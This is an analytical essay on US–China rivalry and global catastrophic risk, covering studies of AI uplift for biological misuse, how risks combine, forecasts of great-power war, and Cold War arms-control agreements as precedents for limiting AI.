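AI also makes it easier to forge laboratory notes, patient records or a recording of a scientist confessing. A government accused on the basis of its rival's AI analysis would have no reason to accept the conclusion unless it could examine the model and the data. AI will probably speed up honest investigations but do little for those in which one side withholds evidence. Joint investigations would help, but they require far more trust than the two countries have now.

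### How much AI helps novices, experts and states

Researchers use the term *uplift* for the added ability to do harm that AI gives a person or group. The amount of uplift depends greatly on who is using the AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best laboratory evidence on whether AI helps novices. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stood in for parts of the work of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Neither group received any guidance.

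In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the three central tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The models often made mistakes in the most technical work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, people with AI tended to get further through each task before they failed. Hong and his co-authors pooled all the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

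Only nine people completed the central tasks, so the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It can rule out that mid-2025 models turn novices into competent virologists, but not that they help moderately. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case, because models improve and people learn to use them better. The trial is still much better than earlier evidence. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, lists earlier laboratory trials with only eight and ten participants.

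AI helps novices much more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The models often did even better alone. These two trials used models from the same period, and together they suggest that the novices' main difficulty was in the laboratory, where they lacked practical skill.

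Newer systems may reduce that difficulty. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading AI agents match or exceed human experts on tasks that combine biology with programming, and that one older model completed a routine procedure on a laboratory robot. This is still far from completing a whole project unaided, but a novice who can hand work to a machine needs less skill than one who must do everything by hand.

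People with some training probably gain more. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Experts can also use AI to move into neighbouring fields. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases show that skilled people ask for such help, but they are weaker evidence of intent, because research that could support a weapon can also have a legitimate purpose.

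Developers have become more cautious about their models since Hong's trial. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapon and a higher one for new kinds. It treats Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, as having reached the lower threshold. It placed Mythos 5, a more powerful model, below the higher threshold, but was less sure of this and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards.

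According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a model reaches the higher threshold if it could replace the extremely specialised experts that a well-resourced team would need to build a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not. Anthropic had changed the threshold's wording earlier in the year, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The old wording covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams that already had experts. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to reach, because a model could give such teams a lot of help without being able to replace extremely specialised experts.

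Competition can also weaken these judgements. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether a new model helps novices plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, does. The comparison makes sense for one release, since a model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. This is one of the few ways a race between American and Chinese companies could directly increase the biological danger from small groups.

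Rivalry otherwise affects biological risk mainly through states, and none of these trials measured how much AI would help a state. A state already has virologists and laboratories, so it would gain little from a chatbot's basic advice. It could gain more from AI that speeds up research or replaces rare specialists, and it could train its own model without safeguards.

AI might also help a state keep its programme secret. Defectors exposed the Soviet programme, and a programme that needs fewer people has fewer possible defectors. Suppose each insider has a 1-in-100,000 chance of defecting in any year. Over the 17 years from 1972 to 1989, the chance of at least one defection would be 82% for a programme with 10,000 insiders and 8% for one with 500. The defection rate and staff sizes are invented, and no evidence shows that any government is using AI in this way. But the point at which AI can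 replace specialists may matter for detecting weapons programmes as well as for building them.

There is little evidence of AI-assisted biological attacks by proxies. A state could in principle give a proxy the expertise or materials, but the proxy might lose control of the disease, or investigators might trace it back to the state. Drones and missiles are easier to aim and to stop using than a disease.

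### The shared interest in stopping disease

Disease crosses borders, so the United States and China should find it easier to cooperate on preventing pandemics than on almost anything else. A lead in AI might let one of them dominate the other, but neither could expect to gain such power by starting a pandemic that also killed its own people. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War, which is somewhat encouraging.

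This is a strong argument against deliberately using a contagious disease, the kind of attack most likely to cause a global catastrophe. It is weaker for weapons that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax. It might also fail after a nuclear war, when the attacker's own country would have much less left to lose. Zilinskas thinks Soviet planners may have intended biological weapons partly for use against the survivors of such a war.

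A shared interest in preventing pandemics does not stop states from preparing for biological war. The Soviet Union helped to eradicate smallpox while its military kept the virus as a weapon. A state can want to avoid a pandemic and still run a secret weapons programme because it thinks its rival has one. An accident in that programme could cause a pandemic.

The two countries' recent record on pandemics is also discouraging. When Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization in January 2025, he complained about its handling of COVID-19, its susceptibility to political influence and China's much smaller contribution to its budget. Rivalry with China was only one of his reasons, and the remaining members still adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics that May, with China's support. But the United States no longer belongs to the main international arrangement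 for dealing with pandemics, which China supports.

The United States and China can each still do a good deal alone. Better ventilation, faster vaccines and early detection protect a country from a natural outbreak, a laboratory accident or an attack, even before anyone knows which it is. They also make biological weapons less useful to a rival. Secret research on dangerous pathogens, even for defence, can instead add to the danger, because a rival that can't see inside the laboratory may conclude that it needs a programme of its own.

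## How far the dangers multiply one another

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. The crisis could in turn speed up the race, and a disease outbreak at the same time might look like an attack. Many writers conclude from connections like these that the dangers multiply, and some call the result a *polycrisis*. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a paper on Hungarian industrial policy, defines a polycrisis as crises so entangled that their combined harm exceeds the sum of their separate harms. The term covers both crises that cause each other and crises that share a cause, though these need different remedies.

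### Adding, multiplying and sharing a cause

Two risks *add up* when neither affects the other. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% and the chance of an engineered pandemic is 3%, the chance of at least one is just under 5%. Preventing the AI catastrophe would leave the risk of an engineered pandemic at 3%.

Risks *multiply* when one raises the chance of another. If a war would double the chance of a pandemic, preventing the war would also make a pandemic less likely.

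Risks can also rise together because they have a common cause. Imagine that half of all decades are tense and half are calm. A tense decade has a 40% chance of a crisis and a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe. A calm decade has no crises and a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe. Crises do not affect the AI risk in this example, yet AI catastrophes are twice as likely in decades with a crisis (5%) as in decades without one (2.5%), because only tense decades have crises. Reducing the tension would therefore lower the AI risk, but a hotline that stopped every crisis would not.

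The chance that at least one of several catastrophes happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. But catastrophes that happen together can do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, because a pandemic during a war would kill people whom working hospitals could have saved. The total risk can also exceed the sum of several estimates if each was made assuming that nothing else goes wrong. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* acknowledges this problem in its method, which treats each route from a smaller war to catastrophe separately. The total is too low if the routes reinforce each other, and too high if it counts a common cause, such as the spread of AI, more than once. The paper doesn't try to work out which error is larger.

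### A worked example

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a major crisis between the United States and China in the next decade, and that such a crisis would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 6%. The total risk is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8%.

| Change | Chance of a crisis | AI risk in a crisis | Total AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 6% | 2.8% |
| Halve the chance of a crisis | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |
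| Make crises less dangerous | 20% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Both | 10% | 4% | 2.2% |
| No crises at all | 0% | – | 2.0% |

Either measure alone lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points, but together they lower it by 0.6 rather than 0.8, because preventing a crisis does less good once crises are less dangerous.

A crisis triples the risk in this example, but the possibility of one adds only 0.8 percentage points to the total, because most decades don't have one. Crises would account for half of the total only if they raised the risk to 12%. Safety measures that halved the risk both with and without a crisis would bring the total down to 1.4%, while abolishing crises would bring it down only to 2%. So even if the dangers multiply one another, making peace may not be the best way to reduce them.

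However, rivalry may also contribute to the 2%, since rivals can race in quiet years too. If two friendly countries would face a risk of 1%, rivalry accounts for 1.8 of the 2.8 points, and more than half of that would exist even without crises.

Feedback could increase these effects. Racing may raise tension, which then causes further racing. If each round of added racing is half as large as the one before, the total increase is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times the original. If each round is a tenth as large, the total is about 1.1 times the original, and if each is nine-tenths as large, it is ten times. Nobody has measured this fraction for the United States and China, so we don't know whether the feedback is trivial or enormous.

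### Estimates of great-power war and its share of the risk

Stephen Clare, who had researched great-power conflict at Founders Pledge, published a detailed model, *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, under the pseudonym poppinfresh (2022). He estimated about a 35% chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers before 2100, about a 10% chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War, and a 1–2% chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war.

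Clare divided each route to disaster into steps and gave each step a probability. Most routes had at least one very unlikely step. For example, he gave a 1% chance that a war would lead to a global totalitarian takeover and a 1% chance that such a takeover would be permanent, so even if there is a war, the chance of a permanent takeover is 1 in 10,000.

More than 99% of the risk in his model came from future weapons. He thought there was a better than even chance that someone would invent transformative military technology. His other estimates depended on whether there was a war:

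| | Without a great-power war | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone deploys the technology | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Chance that deployment leads to existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

At the midpoints of Clare's ranges, a war multiplies the chance of catastrophe about fivefold once the technology exists, from about 1.3% to 6.4%. These numbers are his intuitions, and he expected further research to change some of them by a factor of ten. His total of 1–2% also appears to include disasters from new weapons without a great-power war, so peace would not remove all of that risk.

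Clare left out the effects of tension short of war because he was too unsure of them to model them usefully. The argument about AI depends most on these effects, since two countries can race and refuse to cooperate without fighting. He also reported that several academics "kind of hated" the model, partly because it left out feedback, such as new technology making countries more or less hostile.

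Clare noted that his result was close to Ord's. Ord put total existential risk over the next century at one in six and guessed that making great-power war impossible would remove a tenth of that, or about 1.7 percentage points. But making such a war impossible would presumably also remove much of the fear that drives arms races. The two figures therefore don't measure quite the same thing, and their agreement is weak support for either.

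Clare also wrote the profile for 80,000 Hours, so it isn't an independent check. It gives about a one-in-three chance of a great-power war before 2050, close to his earlier figure for the whole period to 2100. It puts the chance that such a war directly does serious damage to humanity's long-term future this century at 0.05–2%. The top of that range is 40 times the bottom because the profile uses two very different methods:

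- *Past wars.* The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a statistical model to battle deaths in wars since 1816. It implies that any war has at least a 1-in-3,300 chance of killing everyone, which comes to about 1.5% over 50 wars. Clare thought this too high, because it extrapolates to a war more than 100 times as deadly as the Second World War, and he lowered it to 1%.
- *Kinds of weapon.* Clare guessed that nuclear, biological, AI, conventional and unknown future weapons each contribute about 0.005%, for a total of 0.025%.

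He then doubled both results to allow for wars that kill fewer people but still ruin the long-term future. According to the profile, this range excludes indirect effects, such as a breakdown in cooperation that leads someone to release a dangerous AI system by mistake. So neither of Clare's estimates shows how much rivalry raises AI risk in peacetime.

### Conditional forecasts from 2025 and 2026

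Hu, Kamel and Story (2025), in *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, asked 20 experts and professional forecasters about a nuclear exchange between the United States and China before 2030. The group put the chance at 1.3%. In the model built from their answers, the chance is 1.2% if China does not attack Taiwan, 1.5% if China attacks but fails to take control, and 2.0% if it succeeds.

These increases look small for such a dangerous war, partly because of how the model is designed. In the model, a war over Taiwan can raise the nuclear risk only by making the United States more likely to move nuclear weapons into the region. The risk is 3.4% once the weapons are there, and no war in the model can raise it above that. The model excludes other routes to nuclear war, such as cyberattacks and false alarms.

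It also treats crises as independent of each other. Hu and colleagues warn that several crises at once could be much more dangerous than the sum of their separate estimates. One possible reason is that simultaneous risks put extraordinary demands on the officials who have to assess and manage them, according to a report by CISS, a security research centre at China's Tsinghua University, based on the views of dozens of experts.

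Forecasters also disagree about the basic level of danger. When Open Nuclear Network (2024) asked about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, the median expert answered 5%, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) answered 1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of experts on the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. In 2025 the institute also asked experts about human-caused epidemics. Their median estimate of the annual risk was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain capabilities.

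None of these surveys asked how AI risk would change if the United States and China fought or cooperated, but the 2026 survey offers part of an answer. If rivalry raised the chance of rapid progress from 50% to 60%, and slow progress were the only alternative, the risk of an AI catastrophe would rise from 6% to 6.8% by the survey's estimates. The 50% and 60% are invented, and the calculation omits the danger that rivals will take fewer precautions at any given speed of progress.

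### Effects that run the other way

Tension can also make the world safer. Clare thought that states afraid of attack might develop defences faster, and that these could also protect against accidents. He added that a divided world might have more varied policies, so countries would be less likely to all make the same mistake. COVID-19, for example, might have done more harm if every country had adopted policies like those of the United States.

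Variety helps most with problems that each country handles at home, and less with an AI system or a pathogen that could escape from one country and harm all the others. If two rival projects each have an independent 3% chance of causing a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 5.9%, so a single joint project with a 3% risk would be safer.

Mutual fear can also make leaders cautious. None of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars became a direct war between the superpowers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* attributes this to successful crisis management rather than low risk. It cites the 1,152 moderately serious false alarms that American warning systems produced between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week.

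The record doesn't establish how dangerous proxy wars were. If there were 40 of them and each had a 5% chance of becoming a superpower war, the chance of avoiding one altogether was only 13%. At 1% each, it was 67%. A high risk per war therefore looks unlikely, but a 1% risk is compatible with the record and would still be far too high for a nuclear war.

Even when leaders manage crises well, a small drop in their success rate can greatly increase the risk of war. If they calm 99 out of 100 dangerous confrontations, a fall to 98 doubles the number that end in war, from one to two. AI could raise or lower that rate, depending on whether it gives leaders more or less time to decide.

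A frightening crisis might lead rivals to accept limits on AI. In the worked example, suppose half of all crises led to such limits and lowered the AI risk to 1%, while the other half still raised it to 6%. The total would be 2.3% instead of 2.8%. Four in five crises would have to lead to such limits for crises to do no harm on average.

### Telling multiplication from coincidence

Global catastrophes are too rare for researchers to count how often one leads to another, but smaller events offer more data. In *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2013) recorded which of 50 global risks were active in each month from 2000 to 2012. A model in which risks can start on their own or be set off by other active risks fitted this record better than one in which they only start on their own. A failure of global governance was likely to start on its own and to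 set off other risks, while cyberattacks started often but seldom set off others.

The method is promising, but a common cause can look like contagion in its results. If a hidden problem sets off one risk in March and another in April, the model may show the first as causing the second. The model also assumes that influence between two linked risks runs in both directions, so it can't show which of them is the cause.

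Accidents that raise tension for reasons unrelated to AI would provide better evidence. In February 2023, for example, the US Secretary of State postponed a visit to Beijing after a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Researchers could check whether AI companies shorten safety tests or governments cancel joint research after such incidents, and compare the results with those from countries outside the dispute.

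False alarms could provide a similar test for nuclear risk, because whether a computer chip fails doesn't depend on diplomatic relations. If commanders responded more aggressively to the same kind of alarm in tense months than in calm ones, that would be good evidence that tension makes accidents more dangerous.

Surveys could also help. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested conditional trees, a method for finding the events that would most change people's forecasts of AI risk. Forecasters could estimate that risk given a US–China war alone, rapid AI progress alone, both, and neither. If their estimates were 1% with neither, 2% with war alone and 5% with rapid progress alone, the risk with both would be 6% if the effects add and 10% if they multiply.

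A conditional forecast doesn't necessarily measure an effect. In the study by Hu and colleagues, a nuclear exchange is about three times as likely if the United States moves nuclear weapons into the region. But the United States would probably do so only in a severe crisis, which would be dangerous anyway. It would be better to ask how much the same deployment would change the risk in a crisis that was already under way.

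## What Cold War rivals agreed on, and when

The United States and the Soviet Union signed several agreements limiting dangerous technology while they were arming each other's enemies. States can therefore agree to such limits while they are still enemies, though deep cuts in nuclear weapons came only in the last years of the Cold War.

### Smallpox

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate smallpox. His government had only recently returned to the WHO after boycotting it for several years. According to CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, the US government at first saw the plan as a Soviet project that competed with its own campaign against malaria. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* explains that President Johnson backed the plan in 1965 partly because the Vietnam War was damaging America's image in poorer countries. Both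 superpowers wanted influence in the countries where people were still dying of smallpox, so their rivalry gave each a reason to join in.

The Soviet Union supplied 1.4 billion doses of smallpox vaccine and the United States gave $32 million. An American, D. A. Henderson, ran the campaign. When some Soviet vaccine turned out to be ineffective, he settled the matter quietly with his Soviet colleagues. The last natural case appeared in Somalia in October 1977.

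Health workers checked progress by looking for smallpox cases. In India, 130,000 of them periodically searched villages and eventually houses (Henderson and Klepac, 2013, *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*). Neither superpower had much reason to cheat. The United States had been spending $15–20 million a year on controlling smallpox at home, so eradication repaid its contribution in about two years. But neither side had to give up a weapon or reveal a secret, so the campaign is a limited guide to AI.

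The remaining smallpox virus was a harder problem. According to *40 Years without Smallpox* (Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, 2017), only two laboratories, in Moscow and Atlanta, officially kept it by 1984. The WHO could supervise the stocks governments declared, but the Soviet military was secretly keeping smallpox as a weapon.

### After the Cuban crisis

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. A 1958 proposal for a direct line had failed. The United States proposed one in December 1962, and the two governments signed an agreement the following June. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, calls it their first bilateral arms control agreement. The line has stayed in operation ever since.

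The hotline required little trust because neither side gave anything up by installing it, but it also guaranteed little. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the two governments exchanged 20 messages on it. Some were reassuring, but the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also used the hotline to threaten military action. Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet towards Syria. Simon and Simon, in *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War*, conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, especially if ordinary diplomacy can't keep up with it.

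The partial test ban of August 1963 took much longer. Governments had discussed a ban for eight years, and the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* identifies verification as the most persistent obstacle. In 1958 experts from both sides designed a network of 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land, but instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Moscow would allow no more than three visits a year, and Washington wanted at least seven.

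The United States and the Soviet Union voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where each side thought it could detect cheating with its own equipment. It still allowed underground tests. Negotiators finished the treaty in ten days. Verification doesn't explain the timing by itself, because the Soviet Union had rejected a similar British and American proposal in 1962. The Cuban missile crisis later that year probably helped the two sides reach agreement.

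The two countries kept to the ban, which reduced radioactive fallout. They had agreed quickly by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to check and the ones they most wanted to continue. Both went on testing underground, and the historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, judged that the treaty "did little to limit the superpower nuclear arms race".

### Agreements during the Vietnam War

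By 1968 half a million American troops were in Vietnam, fighting an enemy that the Soviet Union armed. That July both superpowers signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and nuclear-armed countries promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that the countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them.

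The superpowers could agree on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it mainly restricted other countries. Neither wanted more nuclear powers, and Moscow particularly feared a West German bomb. The treaty has held fairly well, though India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left in 2003 and built weapons.

Bad relations could still delay arms control. Seven weeks after the signing, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Johnson called off a summit that would have opened talks on limiting missiles, and the talks began only in November 1969, under Nixon.

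They nearly failed at the last moment. In April 1972 American bombers attacking North Vietnam accidentally hit four Soviet merchant ships, according to the Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018). In May Nixon ordered the mining of Haiphong, the port through which Soviet supplies arrived. Two weeks later Moscow received him anyway, and he and Brezhnev signed two agreements on 26 May:

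- *SALT I* froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the limits for land-based missiles as 1,054 silos for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union.
- *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty* allowed each side two missile-defence sites, later one. The idea was that a country with no real defence would have less reason to think it could survive starting a nuclear war, and its rival would need fewer missiles to deter it.

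Each side would monitor the other with its own satellites and other equipment. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains that both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide weapons from it. They also set up a commission to settle disputes. American critics later accused the Soviet Union of violations, and the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists several, including extra silos that might have been for missiles.

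A bigger weakness was that SALT I counted launchers rather than warheads. Both sides fitted more warheads to each missile, so their arsenals became more destructive while the number of silos stayed the same.

At the same summit, the two navies agreed on rules to prevent incidents at sea, such as not pointing guns at each other's ships to simulate an attack. The rules required no inspectors because captains could see violations themselves. The navies met regularly to review complaints. The rules didn't end deliberate confrontations, and in 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. But both navies could keep following the rules when relations worsened, because a navy gained little by breaking them and put both sides at risk of an accident.

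The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years despite disputes. The Soviet Union built a large radar that violated it, and Reagan's lawyers argued for a strained reading that would allow missile defences in space, according to the National Security Archive. The United States withdrew in June 2002, when relations with Moscow were far better than in 1972. It wanted defences against smaller nuclear powers and no longer thought it needed the bargain with Russia.

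### Sharing safety methods

The United States also had a reason to make Soviet weapons safer, because a Soviet weapon that a rogue officer could fire was a danger to Americans. In the early 1960s it began fitting some of its own nuclear weapons with *permissive action links*, locks that prevent anyone from setting off the weapon without a code. In December 1962 a senior Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described such precautions in a public speech, partly for Soviet listeners.

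RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the locks on nuclear weapons as a precedent for helping a rival with safety, and adds that earlier contact between experts made cooperation easier. Public evidence that Americans shared the idea is stronger than evidence that they shared technical details. Describing a lock in general terms carries little risk, but sharing its design might reveal how the weapon works.

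### Deep cuts and what is left of them

In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, while inspectors from each side visited the other's bases. After years of negotiation, the two countries signed START I in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union collapsed. The treaty required large cuts in long-range weapons.

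By then, Gorbachev had accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused, and American leaders had come to believe that he wanted a different relationship. It is hard to tell which change mattered more, because his willingness to admit inspectors was one reason to believe him. Soviet troops were still fighting in Afghanistan when the two leaders signed the 1987 treaty, so relations weren't yet good in every respect.

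The United States left that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. New START remained, limiting each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, Washington was less and less able to tell whether it was complying. According to an official American report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" at times.

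In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification. Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea, but the United States had not formally replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). No treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. American officials say a treaty with Russia alone no longer makes sense, because China is expanding its arsenal too.

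Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this useful but inadequate, because the three countries have held such a dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without limiting any weapons. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said the meeting could be a starting point but there was no reason to expect negotiations soon, according to Sputnik's *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026).

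### The opening between the United States and China

The United States and China had fought each other in Korea and had no diplomatic relations when Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, secretly flew to Beijing in July 1971. They came together mainly out of fear of the Soviet Union. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in 1969, and a Soviet official had asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Nixon also wanted help getting out of Vietnam and more influence over Moscow.

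Nixon visited China in February 1972, and the two governments issued the Shanghai Communiqué. The United States said it did not challenge the view, held on both sides of the Taiwan Strait, that there was one China and Taiwan was part of it. It also accepted the goal of eventually withdrawing its forces from Taiwan. China agreed to build a relationship while American troops were still on the island and Washington still recognised Taiwan's government. Neither gave up its basic position, and they did not establish full diplomatic relations until 1979.

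The US opening to China made war between the two countries much less likely, but it did not bring peace to Asia. China kept arming North Vietnam, and the war there lasted until 1975. In 1971 Nixon was using Pakistan's president as a go-between with Beijing, which gave him a reason to say little while Pakistan's army killed civilians on a huge scale in what is now Bangladesh. In 1979 China invaded Vietnam, weeks after its leader, Deng Xiaoping, had visited Washington. The United States and China, which had backed opposite sides in the Vietnam War, then both helped to arm the fighters resisting Soviet troops in Afghanistan.

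Better relations also did little to limit nuclear weapons. China went on testing them in the atmosphere until 1980, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992 and got a hotline to Washington in 1998. The two countries had grown closer because both opposed the Soviet Union, and neither needed the other to disarm.

The political opening between the United States and China led to scientific work that would otherwise have been difficult. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes the cooperation that followed on nuclear science, power and civil safety. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI, an American nuclear security group, their rivalry has since ended the official cooperation, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026. The US hotline to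 Moscow stayed in place through much worse relations than those between the US and China now.

### How much trust an agreement needs

The record makes more sense if one considers what each side would lose if the other cheated. Suppose a state gains *G* from an agreement that its rival keeps and loses *L* if the rival cheats. Signing is worthwhile if the state thinks the chance that its rival will comply is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). With some invented values:

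| Agreement | Gain | Loss if the rival cheats | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Deep cuts, with inspectors who catch cheating early | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| Deep cuts, without inspectors | 10 | 40 | 80% |

States that deeply distrust each other can therefore agree on a hotline. To agree on deep arms cuts, they need either verification good enough to limit the damage from cheating or much more trust in each other. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. That is true of the hotline, but both superpowers also feared fallout and still argued for eight years about a test ban.

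Several writers have tried to explain how a state's opinion of its rival improves. Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, proposed in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) that one side should start with small concessions. It would announce each one before carrying it out, demand nothing first, and invite the rival to respond. It would make larger concessions only if the rival reciprocated, and would always keep enough nuclear weapons to defend itself.

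Kennedy did something similar in a speech in June 1963, when he promised not to be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. The test ban followed within two months. But Khrushchev had accepted the hotline before the speech, so relations were already improving. The voluntary halt in testing that began in 1958 also looks like Osgood's method, but it collapsed.

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, explained in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a gesture is reassuring only if a state that planned to cheat would be less willing to make it. Suppose the United States puts the chance that its rival is trustworthy at 40%. If the rival makes a friendly speech, which a cheat would make just as readily, the estimate stays at 40%. If it makes a concession that 90% of trustworthy states would make but only 15% of cheats would, the estimate rises to 80%.

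This is a problem for Osgood's plan, because if a concession is small enough to be safe, a cheat can make it too. If 90% of trustworthy states and 75% of cheats would make it, seeing it raises the estimated probability that a state is trustworthy only from 40% to 44%. Ten such concessions would raise it to about 80%, but only if a cheat decided separately each time, and a patient cheat could make all ten.

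Gorbachev gave up much more. He destroyed more than twice as many missiles as Reagan did under the 1987 treaty, announced in 1988 that he would cut his armed forces by half a million troops, and in 1989 let communist governments in Eastern Europe fall. A Soviet leader planning to attack the West would hardly have done all this. Such concessions are convincing because they require a leader to give up so much, which is also why they are rare.

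In *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), the political scientist Charles Kupchan describes a longer process. It usually begins when a state with too many threats to handle makes a concession to a rival. If the rival responds in kind, each begins to expect restraint from the other. Ties between their societies then grow, and eventually their leaders and citizens stop describing each other as enemies. Britain and the United States went through this around 1900, when Britain was worried about Germany and gave way in several disputes in the Americas.

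Kupchan argues that diplomacy has to come first, and that trade does more to deepen a friendship than to start one. The American opening to China fits the beginning of his account. Trade then grew enormously, but the two countries still became rivals again after the Soviet threat disappeared. His successful cases also took years or decades, which is a serious drawback if AI becomes dangerous sooner.

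### Where the comparison with AI fails

Cold War governments owned the weapons they were bargaining over, so if Brezhnev agreed to stop building silos, no Soviet company could keep building them. Private companies build most advanced AI, and a government would have to control those companies before it could keep a promise to limit AI. China's government could probably do this more easily than the US government, which might make Americans suspect that an agreement would bind only them.

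Software is also easy to copy, so inspectors who watched a company delete a dangerous AI model couldn't rule out a copy somewhere else. Inspectors who watched workers destroy a missile knew that it was gone. The WHO faced a problem similar to the AI one with smallpox, since it could supervise the two official stocks but couldn't prove that no others existed.

Governments have no agreed unit to count for AI. Silos were a convenient unit for SALT I because satellites could see them, but they turned out to be a poor measure of destructive power. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably computing power, since large data centres are hard to hide. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, much as extra warheads made each silo more dangerous. The chips that run dangerous systems also run ordinary businesses.

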